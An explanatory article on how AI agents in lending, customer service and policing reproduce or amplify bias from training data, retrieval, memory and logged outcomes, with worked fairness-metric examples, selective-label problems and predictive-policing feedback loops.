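# How AI agents reproduce and amplify bias in data: lending, customer service and policing

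## What an AI agent takes from data, and what bias means

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools, stored records and some form of memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines agents more briefly, as systems that act in the world with limited human oversight. Most agents run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The model can then answer questions, follow instructions and use other software. An agent's decisions depend on the text used to train its model and on the records and messages it receives while it works. If that data reflects unfair treatment, leaves some people out or is out of date, the decisions can be wrong in the same way. In lending, customer service and policing, people can lose money, help or liberty because of such errors.

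Suppose that a lender puts an agent in charge of applications for personal loans. The agent reads an application, confirms the applicant's identity, fetches a credit report, looks up the lender's rules, asks about a gap in the applicant's employment, and then approves or refuses the loan and sets the interest rate. Researchers already test systems much like this one. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark of how well customer-support agents follow a company's procedures, includes a sample dialogue in which an agent verifies a loan applicant's identity, fetches a credit report and assesses the score. The applicant gives the score as 720, but after a call to the score-analysis tool, the agent gives it as 700. The loan may depend on which figure the agent uses.

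Financial firms are adopting AI agents quickly. In a survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of responding financial firms were adopting agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots. About 54% were at least piloting AI of any kind to model credit risk. The survey does not show how many firms let an agent make the final decision on a loan.

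*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes a design simpler than an agent, in which one language model decides from the application and a fixed guidebook. This design is fast, but it has no systematic way to handle missing information, and it may overlook a rule violation when the model has to infer the deciding fact from several others. To address these gaps, developers can add document retrieval, completeness checks and third-party lookups. Each addition brings in more data and so creates another way for bad data to enter the system.

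### Where the data enter

A model first takes in data during pretraining, when it learns from general text. The lender usually has no part in this stage. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on models from outside suppliers. During pretraining, the model picks up statistical associations between groups of people and jobs, incomes or reliability. In a pilot study reported in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models often predicted markedly lower salaries for some groups, even when qualifications were identical. The pilot does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of later stages.

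Developers then train the model further on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model is then adjusted to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The agent therefore picks up the preferences of the people who compared the answers, and outsiders often know little about who they were. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of how reward models treat African American Language, criticises the lack of this information in most preference datasets.

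Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and preference-trained models, five of them in depth, on pairs of sentences that differed in whether they fitted a stereotype. Leading reward models gave higher scores to the sentence that went against the stereotype for race and religion, but to the one that fitted it for gender and occupation. Averaging these opposite tendencies could produce a score near zero. Across 24 models, a higher rank on the standard benchmark was correlated with stronger avoidance of racial stereotypes (0.56) but, if anything, with weaker avoidance of gender stereotypes (−0.37). The tests compared short sentences rather than loan decisions, so they identify a possible source of bias in an agent but don't measure how large that bias would be in lending.

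The data described so far exist before the lender's agent starts work. As it works, the agent also retrieves records, such as the credit report, the policy manual and perhaps similar earlier cases. *No Free Lunch* (2024) warned that retrieval can undo a model's fairness training without any retraining. The order of the documents also matters. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model answered questions from a ranked list of documents about historical figures, while the researchers varied which groups appeared at which rank. They argue that skewed retrieval can produce skewed answers even from a model that shows little bias by itself. A search tool that ranks old defaults from the applicant's district first might skew the lending agent's answers in the same way.

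Many agents also have a memory, where they store past interactions to retrieve later. For example, a loan officer asking the agent for help with a spreadsheet might complain that people from a certain part of town never answer letters, and the agent saves the exchange. When an application comes in from that part of town weeks later, the memory system could retrieve the remark as relevant and add it to the information used for the decision. Ma and colleagues tested this route by wrapping ordinary questions in a user's frustration with some group, patronising concern for it, or a supposed statistic about it, and letting the agent store the result. A filter for abusive language would be unlikely to flag such remarks.

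When several agents share the work, each agent's data includes messages from the others. One agent may summarise a loan application, and another may decide from the summary without seeing the application itself. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) found that the bias of such a group does not follow from the biases of its members.

The last kind of data is logged outcomes, the lender's records of who repaid and who defaulted. The lender may use them to train the next version of the system or give them to the agent as examples. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the whole process as a cycle, because the decisions a model influences change the world that the next round of data comes from.

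Unlike a system that only returns a score, an agent can also change the records directly. IBM's *Introduce data bias risk for AI*, an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, describes how an agent that modifies a dataset or database can bias a resource that it or others will use. If the lender's agent marks an applicant's file "income doubtful" because a payslip was in an unfamiliar format, the mark may still be there when another agent reviews the same person's credit limit, and it will look like any other entry.

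### Kinds of bias in the data

"Biased data" can refer to several problems that need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague's model for rating job candidates seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more data on women, but his model doesn't improve, because it was trained on ratings by people who underrated women, and the added ratings have the same bias.

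Historical bias is present when the data are accurate and the problem lies in the world they describe. *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (Turner Lee, 2025), submitted to a committee of the US House of Representatives, cites a survey that placed 45% of Black households in the middle or upper wealth tiers in 2021, against more than 70% of white and Asian households. A lender that records every applicant's savings accurately will record that difference, and an agent that gives weight to savings will act on it. Whether the agent should do so is a question about values, so better record-keeping cannot settle it.

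Representation bias arises when the data contain too few examples of a group for the model to learn about it reliably. Data that a lender collects through a smartphone app will underrepresent older and poorer people, who are less likely to own smartphones, so the lender's predictions about them will be less reliable. Turner Lee makes a similar point about Black and Hispanic applicants, who more often have a limited credit history.

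Measurement bias occurs when the recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the one that matters, and a worse one for some groups than for others. A lender wants to know whether an applicant pays what she owes. If the credit report lists mortgage payments but not rent, paying on time helps a homeowner's application but not a tenant's. Enough data would average out random errors, as Suresh and Guttag note, but these errors consistently put tenants at a disadvantage.

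A model learns by making its average error small on its training data. Selection bias, in the statistician's sense, means that the cases in that data follow a different distribution from the cases the system will face. A lender's repayment records almost inevitably have this bias, because they cover only the people to whom it lent. Suresh and Guttag distinguish selection bias from representation bias, because a sample that matches the applicant population can still serve a minority badly. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, it makes up 5% of such a sample, and that may be too few cases to learn from.

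One loan book can suffer from all four.

### What the law calls discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. For credit in the United States, the governing statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. PolicyRisk's *CFPB Tweaks Credit Rules to Fight Hidden Lender Biases* (2026) lists the Act's protected characteristics: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. The protection covers every aspect of a credit transaction, from the application to debt collection, so it applies to the questions an agent asks as well as its final answer.

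Deleting these traits from the file does not remove them from the decision, because other information reveals them. A proxy is a permitted piece of information, such as a neighbourhood or a name, that indicates a protected characteristic. Turner Lee mentions location and names as signals of race, and adds that lenders can predict financial behaviour from the type of device an applicant uses, the email provider, or whether the applicant capitalises her name. Proxies usually signal more than one thing. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models in hiring, lending and medical triage, uses names chosen to suggest race and gender. A check of the names found that they conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but that perceived social class varied with race. A system that responds to such a name may therefore be responding to race or to class.

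American law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender asks for a larger deposit from women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more without sufficient justification. A minimum loan size could be such a rule if it shut out most applicants from one group and did little to reduce losses. A lender that selects postcodes because they track race is still practising disparate treatment, even if it never uses race directly. Disparate impact is the more natural complaint when a model selects the same postcodes only because they helped it to predict default, since nobody intended to discriminate.

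A recent change in federal policy therefore matters a good deal for agents. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation under the Act, removed the "effects test" from it. The bureau takes the position in *12 CFR Part 1002* that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Two organisations sued over the CFPB's rule in October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the consumer group that helps to represent them. New Jersey has had its own broad disparate-impact rules since late 2025, and mortgage lenders are now challenging them in court, as Lee (2026) described in *MBA files lawsuit to halt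 New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*.

### Measuring fairness in decisions

Whatever the law requires, anyone who wants to know whether the lender's agent is fair has to choose what to count. Suppose the agent has decided 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and we know which applicants are creditworthy, meaning that they would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
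| Creditworthy | 750 | 650 |
| Approved | 700 | 560 |
| Approved and creditworthy | 650 | 520 |
| Approval rate | 70.0% | 56.0% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Share of the creditworthy who are approved | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Share of the approved who are creditworthy | 92.9% | 92.9% |

The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group. Here it is 56% divided by 70%, or 0.80. Equal rates, known as demographic parity, would give a ratio of 1. Federal guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as a warning sign, so group B is exactly at the threshold. The guidelines were not written for loans, and the National Law Review reported plans to rescind their interpretive parts, with final action projected for November 2026.

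Approval rates don't take into account who would repay. Equality of opportunity requires that creditworthy applicants, those who would repay, have the same chance of approval in each group. The agent doesn't meet this requirement, because it approves 650 of the 750 creditworthy applicants in group A (86.7%) and 520 of the 650 in group B (80.0%). It rejects 130 creditworthy applicants from group B and 100 from group A, even though group A has more creditworthy applicants.

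Among approved applicants, 650 of 700 in group A and 520 of 560 in group B are creditworthy, which is 92.9% in both groups. Statisticians call this share precision. A manager who looked only at how the loans turned out would see the same default rate in both groups and might well conclude that the agent was even-handed. But the same 2,000 decisions are unequal by the other two measures, and no change to the agent could make all three equal while the groups differ in their share of creditworthy people.

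The lender also could not fill in this table from its own records. It knows whom it approved and, in time, which of them repaid, so it can calculate the approval rates and precision. It never learns how many of the 300 people it refused in group A, or the 440 in group B, would have repaid. It can therefore easily compute the measure on which this agent looks best, but not the one that matters most to creditworthy applicants, which is how likely they are to be approved.

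The agent may also do more than approve or reject an application. In AgentFairBench's lending task, the model also chooses one of five interest-rate tiers, so the test can detect when a qualified applicant gets the loan but at a higher rate. In one version, the model may ask for a further piece of information, and the researchers measure whether it does so more often for some names than for others. The profiles are otherwise identical, so the test can compare how the model treats the same application under two names. The table compares different people, so group B's lower approval rate could have come from their finances, from the agent's handling of them, or from both.

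Some of the gap would remain even if the lender made no mistakes. A lender that approved all creditworthy applicants and no others would have approval rates of 75% and 65%, a ratio of 0.87. The agent's ratio of 0.80 is worse, but it might still be better than that of the loan officers who did the job before. Whether the agent has amplified the gap, meaning made it larger, therefore depends on whether we compare it with the error-free lender or with the loan officers.

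## When bias is reproduced and when it is amplified

Bias is amplified only relative to a baseline. The lender could choose from at least five baselines, including the error-free lender and the loan officers. The agent reproduces the bias if its gap between groups is the same as the baseline's, and amplifies it if its gap is larger. The table compares the agent's gap of 14 percentage points (70% against 56%) with five baselines. The error-free lender's gap is 10 points (75% against 65%), and the other four gaps are illustrative.

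| Baseline | Gap in the baseline | The agent's 14-point gap is | What the comparison can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past loan decisions in the training data | 14 points | Reproduction | Did training add to the bias? |
| The world: who would repay | 10 points | Amplification | Does the agent exaggerate a real difference? |
| The loan officers it replaced | 18 points | Reduction | Did applicants gain from the switch? |
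| The underlying model alone | 9 points | Amplification | Do the records, tools and memory add bias? |
| The same agent a year ago | 12 points | Amplification | Is the gap growing? |

All five rows can be true of one agent, so a vendor who quotes the loan officers' figure and a critic who quotes the repayment figure can both be right and disagree only about which comparison matters. The result also depends on whether the disparity is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If the lender halved both approval rates, to 35% and 28%, the gap would shrink to 7 points while the adverse impact ratio stayed at 0.80.

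### How a decision enlarges a difference

Suppose a model estimates that everyone in group A has an 82% chance of repaying and everyone in group B has a 78% chance, and a lender's AI agent approves anyone at 80% or above. The agent would approve all of group A and none of group B. A four-percentage-point difference in the estimates would become a hundred-point difference in approvals, even though the estimates may be accurate and the agent applies the same rule to everyone. With a cut-off of 75%, the agent would approve everyone in both groups.

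Real estimates vary within a group, which reduces the effect. If they follow a bell curve around the same two averages, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the agent approves about 66% of group A and 34% of group B. A wider spread makes this gap smaller, so amplification is worst when the model has little information about individuals and relies on the average for their group. A lender that adjusted the interest rate in proportion to risk, and refused nobody, would reproduce the difference at roughly its original size.

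Language models can do the same with words. Suppose 60% of the sentences about an occupation in the training text use "she" and 40% use "he", and the model has learned this pattern exactly. If the software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, the output keeps the 60/40 split. If it always picks the most likely word, every sentence uses "she". Many systems use a setting called temperature, which makes the most likely words even more likely when it is below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the split becomes 69/31.

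Training for accuracy encourages this exaggeration. If "she" is correct 60% of the time, always guessing "she" is right 60% of the time, while guessing in 60/40 proportion is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). An agent that has to approve or refuse a loan must also choose one answer. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) derives a related result for recommendation systems built on the transformer, the design behind most language models. Small differences in how often items appear in the data can become large differences in how often the system shows them.

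### Measuring amplification

The standard measure of amplification comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which trained a model to label photographs with an activity and the sex of the person doing it. For each activity, the researchers compared the share of women in the training labels with the share in the model's predictions for new photographs. Women were 67% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the predictions. Averaged over all activities, the bias towards the more common sex grew by 5 percentage points, and by 7 where one sex already made up at least 70%, although fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The researchers then forced the model's predictions to stay close to the training proportions, which removed about 40% of the amplification and barely affected accuracy.

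In a second test, on objects in photographs, the average growth was about 4 points. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed these results and found that the measure mixed two kinds of error: a person's sex can influence which object a model reports, and the object can influence which sex it reports. Men appeared in 70% of the keyboard pictures in the data and 83% in the predictions. The model's error was to report people as men too often when there was a keyboard in the picture. The increase might suggest that it also reported keyboards too often in pictures of men, but it reported them too seldom. The part that needed fixing was therefore the one that guessed people's sex.

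They also found that the model labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off until the two figures matched, the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. They did not change the data or retrain the model, so this is good evidence that a cut-off alone can produce most of an apparent amplification.

For loans, the relevant direction of bias is from group to decision. Wang and Russakovsky's measure takes the change in each group's rate from the baseline, counts it as positive if it moves the group further in the direction it already differed from the overall rate, and averages the results. Compared with an error-free lender, the agent's approval rate is 5 points too low for group A and 9 points too low for group B. Group A's baseline approval rate was above the overall rate, so its drop counts as −5, while group B's was below it, so its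 drop counts as +9. The average is +2 points, which is half of the 4-point growth in the gap between the groups, from 10 points to 14.

That calculation needs a correct answer for each applicant, but a sentence with a blank has no correct answer. Wang and Russakovsky showed that the amplification score then depends on the baseline. They used FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to supply pronouns for people in various occupations, and scored the same outputs against several baselines. Amplification was 0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against Wikipedia, which was part of the training text, and −0.125 against US labour statistics. The negative score indicates no amplification, but it doesn't show that the model was unbiased, because the model favoured "he" overall and exaggeration in some occupations cancelled out reductions in others.

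### Whether language models are mirrors or amplifiers

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that language models exaggerate the biases of their training data and of the people who produced it, rather than merely mirroring them, and develop biases the data does not contain. They also argue that many biases grow with each generation of models. They conclude that cleaner data, though worth having, is unlikely to be enough.

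The claim about exaggeration confuses two baselines, the bias in people and the bias in the training text. The four language model studies cited for it compare models with people, and none measures the bias in the training text. The comparisons also vary in quality.

In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed GPT-4o pairs of computer-generated faces and asked which person was more competent. In 88% of cases, it chose the face that people tend to rate higher. From people's ratings of the separate faces, the researchers estimated that human judges would do so about 63% of the time. They leave open whether GPT-4o is more biased than people or only more uniform. If 63 people in 100 prefer one face, a model that always gives the majority's answer will choose that face every time, even if its preference is no stronger than theirs.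 Uniformity alone could still harm a loan applicant. If one loan officer dislikes her face, she can try another, but copies of the same model are likely to agree.

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and Standardized American English and asked what the speakers were like. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly with African American English were more negative than any that Americans had chosen in surveys between 1933 and 2012. However, the surveys asked explicitly about African Americans, while the models saw only the dialect. When the researchers named the group, most of the models, including GPT-4, gave more positive answers than any of the surveys had recorded. Whether the models exaggerate human prejudice therefore depends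 on the test, and the study has no human results on the dialect test for comparison. Hofmann and colleagues also trace the prejudice to web text, which developers filter for open racism but not for dialect prejudice, so better filtering might help.

Neither of the other two studies concerns prejudice against social groups. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. Its ratings moved towards the essay's position by more than is usual in human experiments. That comparison divides the shift by the spread of the answers, and a smaller spread makes the shift look larger. Repeated runs of one model may well vary less than different people do. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models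 preferred inaction more strongly than the people did, but they were also more altruistic. Wording may account for some such differences. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

There is also contrary evidence. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 56 models for favouritism towards "we" and hostility towards "they". They found that these biases were at about the human level and that selecting the training data more carefully could reduce them.

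The claim that models develop new biases has better support. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues had models play a hiring game with applicants from four invented groups. In each of 40 rounds, the model chose one of four applicants, one from each group, for a job and learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job. The researchers measured how concentrated each group became in particular kinds of job, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over four kinds) to 2 (confined to one). Fair random assignment scored 0.25, human players 0.84 and the leading models 1.39 on average.

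The groups' names could not explain this, because the jobs each group got varied a good deal from run to run. If a model happened to succeed with a doctor from one group, it kept choosing doctors from that group. The bias came from the record the model built up as it played. Every applicant was equally good, so the model could keep repeating successful choices without being penalised for the resulting segregation. Explicitly asking for diversity reduced segregation more reliably than any other remedy the researchers tried.

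Other biases that look new may come from the data. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found that two models followed reports of what other people had done, even when the reports clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. They suggest that a model can acquire a bias from scientific papers that describe that bias.

Evidence that bias grows with each model generation is mixed. In the hiring game, newer and larger models segregated the groups more. On the competence test with faces, GPT-5 chose the expected face 94% of the time, more often than GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 89% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether models associate a Dutch street dialect with names that suggest a migration background. The association was strongest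 in some of the newer models but had no consistent relation to model size. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for systematic errors of judgement and found that larger size reduced such errors by up to 39.5%.

Marin-Llobet and her or his colleagues' doubt about cleaner data does not depend on a general law of amplification.

The cut-off turned accurate estimates into a hundred-point gap, and the hiring game began with groups that did not differ. In both cases the data were sound, and the inequality came from how the system used them.

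### When the difference between groups is real

A defender of the lender's agent can object that if 82% of group A and 78% of group B really do repay, an agent that uses the difference is predicting accurately, which is not bias. The lender may also have a good reason for its 80% cut-off. Suppose a repaid loan earns £100 and a default costs £400, so lending breaks even at 80%. Lending to 100 people from group A then earns £1,000, and lending to 100 people from group B loses £1,000. A lender that ignores the difference earns less, and may charge everyone more to make up for it. Wang and Russakovsky's measure builds in a similar assumption about accuracy, since a perfectly accurate model scores zero on it.

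Recorded outcomes may be wrong. Wang and Russakovsky discuss COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Its predictions show almost no amplification at nearly any cut-off. But the outcome data in this field usually come from arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. A tool can match such records perfectly and carry their bias forward. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS also labelled very different proportions of two racial groups as high-risk. That disparity does not prove that the records are wrong, because well-calibrated predictions can produce such a disparity whenever the groups' true reoffending rates differ. Any argument that the records are wrong has to rest on how the police and courts made them.

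Repayment is easier to record than crime, but a lender can still distort it. Charging one group higher interest makes default more likely in that group, and the defaults then look like evidence of risk. Bias can also arise when groups do not differ to begin with. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) examines how people come to see differences between such groups, much as the models did in the hiring game.

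Another reply is that the lender treats individuals unfairly even if the difference is real. Of the 100 people in group B whom the lender refuses, 78 would have repaid. They are denied loans because of what other members of their group do. The defender can answer that all prediction works this way, since a lender also refuses people with low incomes because of how others with low incomes behaved. Anyone who objects on behalf of the individual therefore has to explain why some traits should be treated differently from income. One reason is that people do not choose their race. Another is that the same trait may also count against them with employers and landlords.

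The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from judging applicants by race or sex, however well these predict repayment. The objection is stronger for proxies, because a postcode can help predict repayment as well as race. The lender may be able to avoid part of the conflict by learning more about each applicant. Rent records, for example, could help the agent tell some of the 78 who would repay from the 22 who would not.

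## Records that are selective, out of date or thin

A lender relies on records to learn more about each applicant, but its records leave out the people it refused. They may also describe conditions that have since changed, or contain too little about some applicants to judge them either way. These problems can put one group at a disadvantage even when every entry is correct.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

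A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, so researchers call repayment outcomes "selective labels". In machine learning, a label is the outcome that a model learns to predict.

Suppose the lender's agent estimates that applicants with temporary jobs have a 75% chance of repaying, when the true figure is 85%. The cut-off is 80%, so the agent refuses them all. The lender then gets no new data on how often they repay, and the estimate stays at 75%. Suppose the agent also overestimates the chance for people who run their own businesses, at 85% instead of 75%. It approves them, a quarter of them default, and the lender can correct the estimate at the next update. Errors against applicants therefore tend to last longer than errors in their favour. If temporary work is more common in group B, that group suffers more of the lasting errors. The models in the hiring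 game had a similar problem, since they learned only about the applicants they hired.

Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) studied a lender that approves everyone above a hard cut-off and retrains its model on the results. They proved that if the first cut-off is too strict, and the learning method changes decisions only when it finds errors among the loans made, the lender will not reach the best rule. A strict cut-off produces few such errors, so the method rarely changes the lender's decisions.

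They illustrated a related result with a simulated bank that wants at least 70% of its loans repaid. The bank starts with a credit score cut-off, gathers repayment data and then learns a new rule. When the starting cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the new rule was practically useless to the bank, however much data it gathered. Some lower starting cut-offs led to nearly ideal decisions. A model can sometimes guess correctly about people below the cut-off by extending the pattern found above it, but the lender has no data to check the guess against.

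Selective labels also undermine the tests a lender might use to detect unfairness. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a lender who checks equality of opportunity only on approved applicants will always find perfect equality, because the approval rate among them is 100% in every group.

The lender could instead use a model to guess whether the refused applicants would have repaid. In the opening section's example, the agent approved 86.7% of group A's creditworthy applicants and 80.0% of group B's, which was 520 out of 650. Suppose the lender's guesses are right for group A, but in group B they identify only 44 of the 130 creditworthy applicants who were refused. The lender then counts 564 creditworthy applicants in group B and calculates an approval rate of 92.2%, so the agent appears to favour group B. The more a lender underestimates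 how many of the people it refused were creditworthy, the fairer its refusals look. Valdrighi and colleagues derived the size of this distortion, which depends on how many people the lender refuses in each group and how wrong its guesses about them are.

Estimates of accuracy have the same weakness. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for example if defendants denied bail would not have reoffended. In a simulation in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), testing a model on previously approved applicants suggested that about 1% of the loans it approved would go bad. On a representative sample of applicants, the figure was about 21%.

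It is hard to compare the agent with the loan officers it replaced. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve. If the agent would approve someone the officers refused, the lender has no repayment record to show who was right.

### How patrols produce their own evidence

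Police officers discover offences only where they go. What they find can influence where they go next, which creates a feedback loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory.

Suppose district A has 60 recorded offences and district B has 40. The urn holds a red ball for each record in A and a black ball for each record in B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send their only patrol to the matching district, and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers an offence, they add another ball of the same colour. The chance of discovering an offence is 10% in both districts, so an even split of patrols would be correct.

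District A gets the patrol 60% of the time, so it also accounts for 60% of the newly discovered offences. When the next ball goes in, A's share becomes 61/101 with probability 0.6 or 60/101 with probability 0.4. Its expected share is therefore 60.6/101, which is still 60%. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the expected share stays at 60% and the police never learn that the districts are alike.

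That is an average over many imaginary cities. In any one city, the share of patrols in district A fluctuates before settling at a level that depends partly on chance. If district A starts with 60 records and the other district with 40, about 95% of cities would end up with between 50% and 70% of patrols in district A. If they start with 6 and 4, the range would be roughly 30% to 86%, because a couple of chance discoveries can permanently set the pattern when there are few records at the start.

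Now suppose the chance of discovering an offence is 10% in A and 11% in B. The correct share for B is 11/21, or about 52%, but in this model B's share tends to 100%, even though A started with more records. The two sets of records grow like savings accounts with different interest rates, where the account with the higher rate eventually holds nearly all the money, however small the difference.

Reaching that limit can take a very long time, however. A rough calculation from the model gives about 3,500 records in each district before B draws level with A, and trillions before B receives 90% of the patrols. The limit therefore does not predict what would happen in a real city whose districts differ so little in crime. Larger differences in crime speed up the process, and so does discarding old records. Ensign and colleagues ran a version with incident records and estimates of drug use from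 Oakland, California, in which each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The busier of two regions should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the patrols converged on that region entirely.

If the police always patrol the district with the most records, the gap in records grows from the first day. Every patrol goes to A, even though the districts have equal crime. After 100 discoveries, A has 160 of the 200 records, and its lead looks like strong evidence that it has more crime. The lender's hard cut-off works in the same way. Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol, a commercial prediction program, as sending officers each day to the areas with the highest predictions. In their own simulations, however, they chose districts at random in proportion to the records or predictions.

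Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because they can come from a district without a patrol. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts district B's long-run share at about 54% if reported and discovered offences carry equal weight, much closer to the correct 52% than to 100%. But this result depends on residents in both districts reporting crime in proportion to how much there is.

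Real crime patterns also shift between neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew in most of its simulated scenarios, but not when changes in recorded crime drew police towards other neighbourhoods. The later section on policing covers actual patrols.

### Correcting for where the police looked

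Ensign and colleagues' correction gives less weight to an offence if the police discovered it in a district they were likely to patrol. One version discards some discoveries from the data at random. If the police patrol one district 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, this version discards 90% of the offences they discover in the first district and 10% of those they discover in the second.

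With the 60/40 split and equal crime, 1,000 days of patrols would yield about 60 discoveries in A and 40 in B. The police keep 40% of the discoveries from A and 60% of those from B, which leaves 24 from each. If the chance of a discovery in B is 11% rather than 10%, they keep 24 from A and about 26 from B, close to the true ratio of 10 to 11. Another version keeps every discovery but divides each area's total by its probability of a patrol, so 60/0.6 and 40/0.4 both give 100. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

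In the simulations, the corrected system settled near the true crime rates. The correction requires the police to know how likely each patrol was to be sent to its district, and to visit every district at least occasionally. If they never patrol B, they discover no crime there, so there is nothing to weight and no way to estimate B's crime rate.

The correction also depends on a condition that is harder to meet, which is that discoveries reflect actual crime once a patrol is present. Suppose officers in A record twice as many minor offences as officers in B would in the same circumstances. The correction removes the effect of how often officers visited A, but not of how they behaved there, so A still appears to have twice as much crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime data are skewed by area and type of offence, and that their solution might fail as a result.

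### Records that were once right

Other records were accurate when made but have since become misleading. Drift, a change in the world that makes the patterns in older data wrong, can start with a change in the applicants. For example, average credit scores in the United States have been rising. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) argues that a lender that keeps its old cut-off during such a change, and never tries lending to people below it, can end up with a cut-off that is too high and approve too few people from minority groups.

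A recession might also hit one group harder than another. Suppose the share of group B who would repay falls from 65% to 55%, while the agent still approves 80% of those who would repay and about 11% of those who would not. Group B's approval rate falls from 56% to 49%. If nothing changes in group A, the adverse impact ratio drops from 0.80 to 0.70, even though the agent has not changed and still approves creditworthy people at the same rate.

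*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that if the rate of an outcome changes within a group, but people with a given outcome look the same as before, fairness measures based on error rates stay exactly the same, while others can change. A lender that passed a fairness test last year therefore needs to know whether the test was based on error rates.

Drift can also change what a trait predicts. During the American housing crisis of 2007 to 2009, mortgage delinquencies rose sharply among borrowers with high credit scores. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) measured the accuracy of a widely used score by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen borrower who will repay above a randomly chosen one who will default. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The score's AUC averaged about 0.85 but dropped notably during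 the crisis. A machine-learning model that they refitted for each quarter, using data two years old, stayed near 0.91. The regular refitting may have helped, though the model also differed from the score in other ways.

The effect on groups can vary from year to year. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the gap in approval rates between racial groups ranged from about 1 to 3 percentage points. It shifted most in simulated recessions, when employment data had more influence on the predictions. Recalibrating the model by group reduced the gaps, but in American lending, adjusting individual scores by race could amount to disparate treatment.

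Records can also become outdated when rules change. A lender that used to require two years in the same job may now accept one, but an agent that retrieves the old manual will keep refusing people who changed jobs 18 months ago. The same can happen if the agent has saved the old rule in its own memory. Or the lender may start to count a loan as in default after 90 days without payment instead of 60. Old and new entries marked "default" then refer to different things, but a model trained on both will treat them as the same outcome.

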